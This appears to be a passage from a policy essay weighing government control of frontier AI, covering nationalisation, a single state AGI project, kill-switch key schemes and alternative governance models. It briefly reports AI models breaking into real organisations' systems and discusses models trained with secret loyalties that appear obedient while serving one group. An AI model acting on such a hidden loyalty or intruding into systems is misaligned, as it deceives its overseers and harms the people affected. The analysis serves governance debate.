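Thayer (2026) defends the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of essential military technology shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of it. The appeals court majority in Washington also rejected the claim of retaliation. These are good reasons for the military to buy elsewhere, but they don't justify making a contractor stop using Claude for work unrelated to defence.

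The June order is harder to judge because the government never fully explained it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that officials hadn't published the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed it and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick described the aim as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That is too vague for another developer to follow. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

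Unpredictable penalties can damage oversight, even if officials had secret evidence that justified acting at once. A developer that doesn't know which conduct will get its model banned has more reason to please officials than to improve its tests, and it may tell them less. Thirty-eight people who work at major AI companies warned the district court that the blacklisting could discourage experts from discussing how AI might cause catastrophes. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

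A law could keep the speed of the June order while removing much of its arbitrariness. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set out in statute. The law could let a regulator suspend a model immediately for 14 days. To extend the suspension, the regulator would have to publish its reasons, hear the developer, and show that it would treat a rival's model with the same abilities the same way. A judge could examine any evidence too dangerous to publish. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under such a law the Commerce Department would have had to justify extending them past the 14th day.

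## When the government owns and runs frontier AI

A government that owned a frontier developer could tell its own staff to stop, without having to threaten the company or defend a suspension in court. Some people therefore want the state to take over the companies. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that is too dangerous to leave to its private owners. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" of superintelligent AI, which The Cairo Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning.

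Nationalising a developer wouldn't by itself give the state a cluster. A government that took over Anthropic would get its models, staff and leases, but very few chips. To own the machines too, it would have to buy them from Amazon, Google and the other owners, or build its own.

The law is another obstacle. In 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely. The companies would cost trillions of dollars at market prices, and seizing them for less would meet strong legal and political opposition. But Congress could give a president the authority Truman lacked, and in a crisis it might do so quickly.

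Supporters of a state project argue that it would reduce racing between developers, protect models better from theft, be accountable to voters and share the gains of AI more widely.

### Would a single project slow the race?

Developers that fear losing to a rival have a reason to cut testing short, and a single public project would have no domestic rivals. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines merging all Western development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. It accepts that a merger would probably reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them.

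Rivals can also make each other safer, because each has a reason to look for faults in the others' models and to appear more responsible. The discovery that Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems came after OpenAI disclosed similar break-ins. A single project with no rivals would have had no such disclosure to learn from.

The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. If American developers were 12 months ahead and pooling their chips gained them another six, the project could pause for up to 18 months at a dangerous moment without falling behind. But if China responded by merging its own developers and gained eight months, the lead would shrink to ten months. Bureaucracy could shrink it further. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause, however large its lead.

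### Would its models be harder to steal?

Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of the research institute RAND's five security levels, the level likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. A state project could get help from intelligence agencies and would have fewer separate systems to defend.

A single government project would also be a more attractive target. Forethought expects foreign governments to attack it harder and perhaps earlier, and points out that a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect. Most thieves would probably find one well-guarded project harder to steal from than several companies, but China might not, because it has the skill to attack such a project and would have more reason to try. The Manhattan Project was extremely secretive, yet Klaus Fuchs and others passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

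A government could require the same protection at private companies. At the highest levels, this would mean intrusive background checks, travel restrictions and work in windowless rooms without personal devices. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and drive away staff, and says companies are unlikely to adopt them unless their competitors have to as well. This is a good argument for imposing the rules by law, which a government could do while leaving the companies in private hands.

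### Who would have a say, and who would gain?

Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. This is a strong argument for public control of decisions that affect everyone, provided that voters and their representatives know what the project is doing. The Manhattan Project did not meet this condition. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Vice President Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. The secrecy that protects a project from spies also makes it harder for voters to oversee, so the claims about security and democracy are in tension.

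An American project would also give no vote to the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. Bostrom compares the project with share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). Even if all Americans had an equal stake in the project, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96, compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for shares in companies.

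Shareholders fare better in that comparison on profits than on votes. Bostrom illustrates how a company might separate the two by describing some shares with one vote each and others with 1,000. If founders held 1% of the shares, all with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would cast 91% of the votes.

The argument about sharing the gains depends on what the government pays. If it bought OpenAI at its 2026 valuation of $850 billion, existing shareholders would receive the value of the profits investors already expect. The public would gain financially only if the company exceeded those expectations. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would avoid this problem by giving the owners "$20 and bus fare", but the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes property. The Sanders bill is an attempt to avoid this requirement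 through a tax that companies pay in shares. An ordinary tax on profits would also share the gains, without the government having to run the companies.

### One body as developer, user and overseer

The main objection to a state project is that the same government would build the most capable AI, use it and judge whether its use was acceptable. Regulators already struggle to penalise public bodies. This one would also have an army, a police force and tax records, and its AI could make all of them more powerful.

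People who seize power unlawfully have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to process orders and technicians have to keep communications running, and any of them can refuse or warn the public. With AI that could plan operations, search intercepted messages and control drones, a would-be dictator would need fewer people to cooperate.

Forethought gives three reasons why a single project would make a coup more likely. First, its leaders could more easily keep the best models to themselves. A company with competitors has to sell its best models or lose business, but a single project could withhold its best models from everyone outside the government.

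Under government ownership, someone could also more easily train a model to have a secret loyalty, so that it serves one person or group while appearing to follow its official instructions. Detecting a secret loyalty takes expertise and access, and without rival developers, fewer independent experts would be able to expose it.

The third reason is the loss of separate centres of power. The president's staff can direct each project more closely when there are fewer of them. Anthropic, which has its own lawyers and customers, could refuse the Department of War's demands and go to court. Employees of a state project could object or resign, but they couldn't withhold the model.

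Forethought's best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it is much more confident that the answer is unclear. It offers arguments about incentives and does not estimate how likely a coup is. No country has yet run a project of this kind.

### The same systems in private hands

An unelected chief executive could also train a secret loyalty into a company's model. Companies don't have to answer freedom-of-information requests, and their owners can quickly dismiss a troublesome safety team. A company with much better AI than everyone else could make a government depend on it and then use that dependence to escape control.

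However, a company can't lawfully order troops into the streets, and the state can take its models off the market, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic. No outside body could do that to a national government's own project, except perhaps a court that the government was willing to obey. The worst case may be a president and a favoured company helping each other when the company has no serious competitor.

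Most of Forethought's argument is about the number of projects, not who owns them. A private monopoly would also have no rivals to expose a secret loyalty. A public developer working alongside several private ones would still have rivals, and it could help officials check what the companies tell them. The case against merging all projects into one state project is therefore much stronger than the case against having any public developer.

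### Checks that could restrain a state project

Congress has overseen a state monopoly on a dangerous technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's nuclear material and the plants that made it, and required the commission to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". The committee learned far more than Congress had during the war, but it also became one of nuclear power's main promoters, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A committee for an AI project would need rotating members and its own technical staff.

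Courts can act only if someone brings them a case, and people rarely sue over a programme they don't know about. The American court that approves intelligence surveillance sits in secret and for years heard only the government's side. It repeatedly approved the mass collection of Americans' phone records. The public learned of the collection only when Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders in 2013. Congress ended that programme in 2015 and let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side. A court that supervised an AI project would need such lawyers from the start, with access to the project's records.

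Inspectors general, who investigate government departments from the inside, could read those records without waiting for a lawsuit. But a president can remove them. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires. That September, a judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors.

Bostrom suggests building another check into the machines. Each of several countries would get a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the data centres. The machines would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the machines.

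Bostrom proposed dividing the keys to protect foreign investors from the US government, but a country could also divide them among its own institutions. Suppose a court, a legislature and three agencies each held one key, and the machines needed messages from four of the five holders to keep running. Any two holders could then stop the project, and a president who controlled all three agencies would still need the court or the legislature to keep it going. Two holders could also stop it for political reasons, so the law would need a quick way to settle disputes.

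These keys control whether the chips run but not which jobs they run. They would have no effect on a copy of the model on other machines. Belfield describes a stricter version, in which the chips can't begin a large training run until every party has approved that particular job. Both versions depend on hardware that the owner can't tamper with.

The project could also publish the rules it trains its models to follow and the number of large training runs it carries out. A published rule against helping anyone stay in office unlawfully would do little unless outsiders could test whether the models followed it. Testers would need access to the versions officials use, because a secret loyalty might be missing from the public version.

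### Four ways to control AI without a national monopoly

In soft nationalisation, a government gains control in steps, through regulation, purchasing and security rules, while the companies keep their property. The Cairo Review describes the likely American sequence. Officials would first require information about models and clusters, then require permission for some training runs and releases. Later they would bring selected models into secure facilities, with priority access to chips and power. A full takeover would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. Triggers could include a Chinese breakthrough or a major training run that officials discovered too late.

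The US government rarely owns shares in American weapons makers, but it is their main customer, vets their staff and places its own employees in their factories. The advantage of the same arrangement for AI is that a company can still refuse a demand and sue. The danger is that officials can take control gradually, without any single decision that Congress or the public gets to debate.

Bostrom's open global investment model would keep AI companies private but open them to shareholders worldwide, including rival governments. The host government could block a product or halt development until the company met safety standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it. The company might put some data centres abroad to make seizure harder. Bostrom hopes that foreign powers with shares and votes would have less reason to race or to sabotage the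 project.

Under the plan, politicians and other powerful people would own shares and so defend the company's property rights. Their shares would also give them a reason to oppose an expensive safety rule. Bostrom also considers a version in which the government would help a single company buy up or obstruct its competitors. That version would keep private ownership but remove the rivals that make it useful as a check.

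Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, modelled partly on the programme that built the F-35 fighter, and compares it with a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership ranks first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. The national project ranks first only on security, and the private one only on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, which Belfield says are meant to contribute to the debate, not settle it.

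The partnership's clusters would be in the United States, and the American government would make the final decisions. Allies could object or leave. Their threat to leave would be strong while the project still needed Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chips, but weak once the clusters were running. If the project did well, governments would eventually merge the remaining private and national projects into it and might let chip companies sell their best products only to it. By then it would have many of the drawbacks of a single national project, although several governments would be watching it.

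*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with skilled researchers but too little computing power to reach the frontier alone. They would pool chips, data and staff, and avoid foreign-owned computing as far as possible. Withholding the technology from everyone else would be harder for this group than for a single state, because members with different interests would have to agree to it.

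Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading cluster would cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, but the New Carlisle site in Indiana had already cost $35 billion by mid-2026, including buildings. At their minimum planned size, the EU's seven gigafactories would together have less computing power than that site. The members would rely on better methods to make up the difference, and they would still have to buy most of their chips from American companies.

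| Arrangement | Who owns the compute | Who can halt a training run | Who can remove the managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single state project | The state | The project's managers or the head of government | The head of government, within limits set by law |
| Soft nationalisation | Companies | The developer, or officials where the law allows | The company's board and shareholders |
| Bostrom's open global investment | Companies, perhaps partly abroad | The developer or the host government; perhaps foreign key-holders acting together | The board and shareholders, though founders may hold most votes |
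| Belfield's allied partnership | Partner states and companies | Mainly the US government | Not specified, but the US government has the final say |
| Abecassis and colleagues' bridge-power project | Mostly member states and their companies | Not specified | Not specified; member states oversee appointed leaders |

The gaps in the last two rows matter more than who owns the chips. Abecassis and colleagues want appointed leaders to act quickly, without the long search for consensus that has slowed other international projects. But in an emergency, members would need to know whether one worried government could stop a run or would have to persuade the others first. Unlike most proposals, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English.

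### The case against government control

Adam Thierer makes a broader objection in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He opposes full public ownership as well as government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft nationalisation". He argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many companies try them, while officials would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support. Companies would then compete for officials' favour and use government protection to keep out newcomers. Thierer also expects the United States to lose ground to other countries and warns of a threat to free speech.

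Thierer's main evidence is the history of communications, in which government-backed monopolies stagnated and customers had few choices. But the largest American telephone monopoly, AT&T, was a private company. Its history is a reason not to protect any company, public or private, from competition. It is less relevant to a public developer that has to work alongside private rivals.

Companies also seek favours without nationalisation, as OpenAI's offer of shares to the Trump administration suggests. Faster innovation may not be an advantage if developers release models before anyone has tested them properly. The Cairo Review's account of China nevertheless gives some support to Thierer's worry about innovation. Chinese officials could compel AI companies far more easily than American officials can, but they have mostly steered private developers instead of seizing them, because a nationalised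 laboratory might lose its best researchers and fall behind.

The concern about speech is harder to answer, because millions of people would ask a state-owned model about the government that owned it. A charter could protect the model's independence, as charters do for some public broadcasters, but a government could change the model's answers much less visibly than it could change a news programme. Private owners can slant answers too, but users can compare models from different companies as long as no company has a monopoly.

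Thierer would rather deal with AI's problems through taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Many supporters of strict oversight could accept that, since such rules can require testing and inspection without public ownership.

### How much depends on a country's institutions

Some of these problems would arise in any country. Merging every developer into one project removes the rivals that could expose its faults, even if the government is honest and competent. A project that holds all the best models is also an attractive target for spies. A government that judges its own project will always have some reason to overlook the project's failures.

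Whether anyone could stop an abuse depends much more on the country. Splitting the keys among several people is useless if the head of government appoints them all, and an inspector's report changes little if newspapers can't print it. In the United States, courts struck down part of the government's punishment of Anthropic in 2026, but the nuclear Safety Board lost most of its members because nobody filled the empty seats. Checks that need a president's cooperation have proved weaker than those a company or citizen can start alone.

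A government AI project could also outlast the government that created it. Voters who trust today's leaders with it would be giving it to future leaders they haven't chosen yet, so the rules have to be strong enough to constrain a much worse government.

Good institutions make a state project safer, but they also make private ownership more valuable as a check on the state. Nationalising a developer changes little where officials can already direct any company they like, but it removes a protection where a company can refuse an official and win in court.
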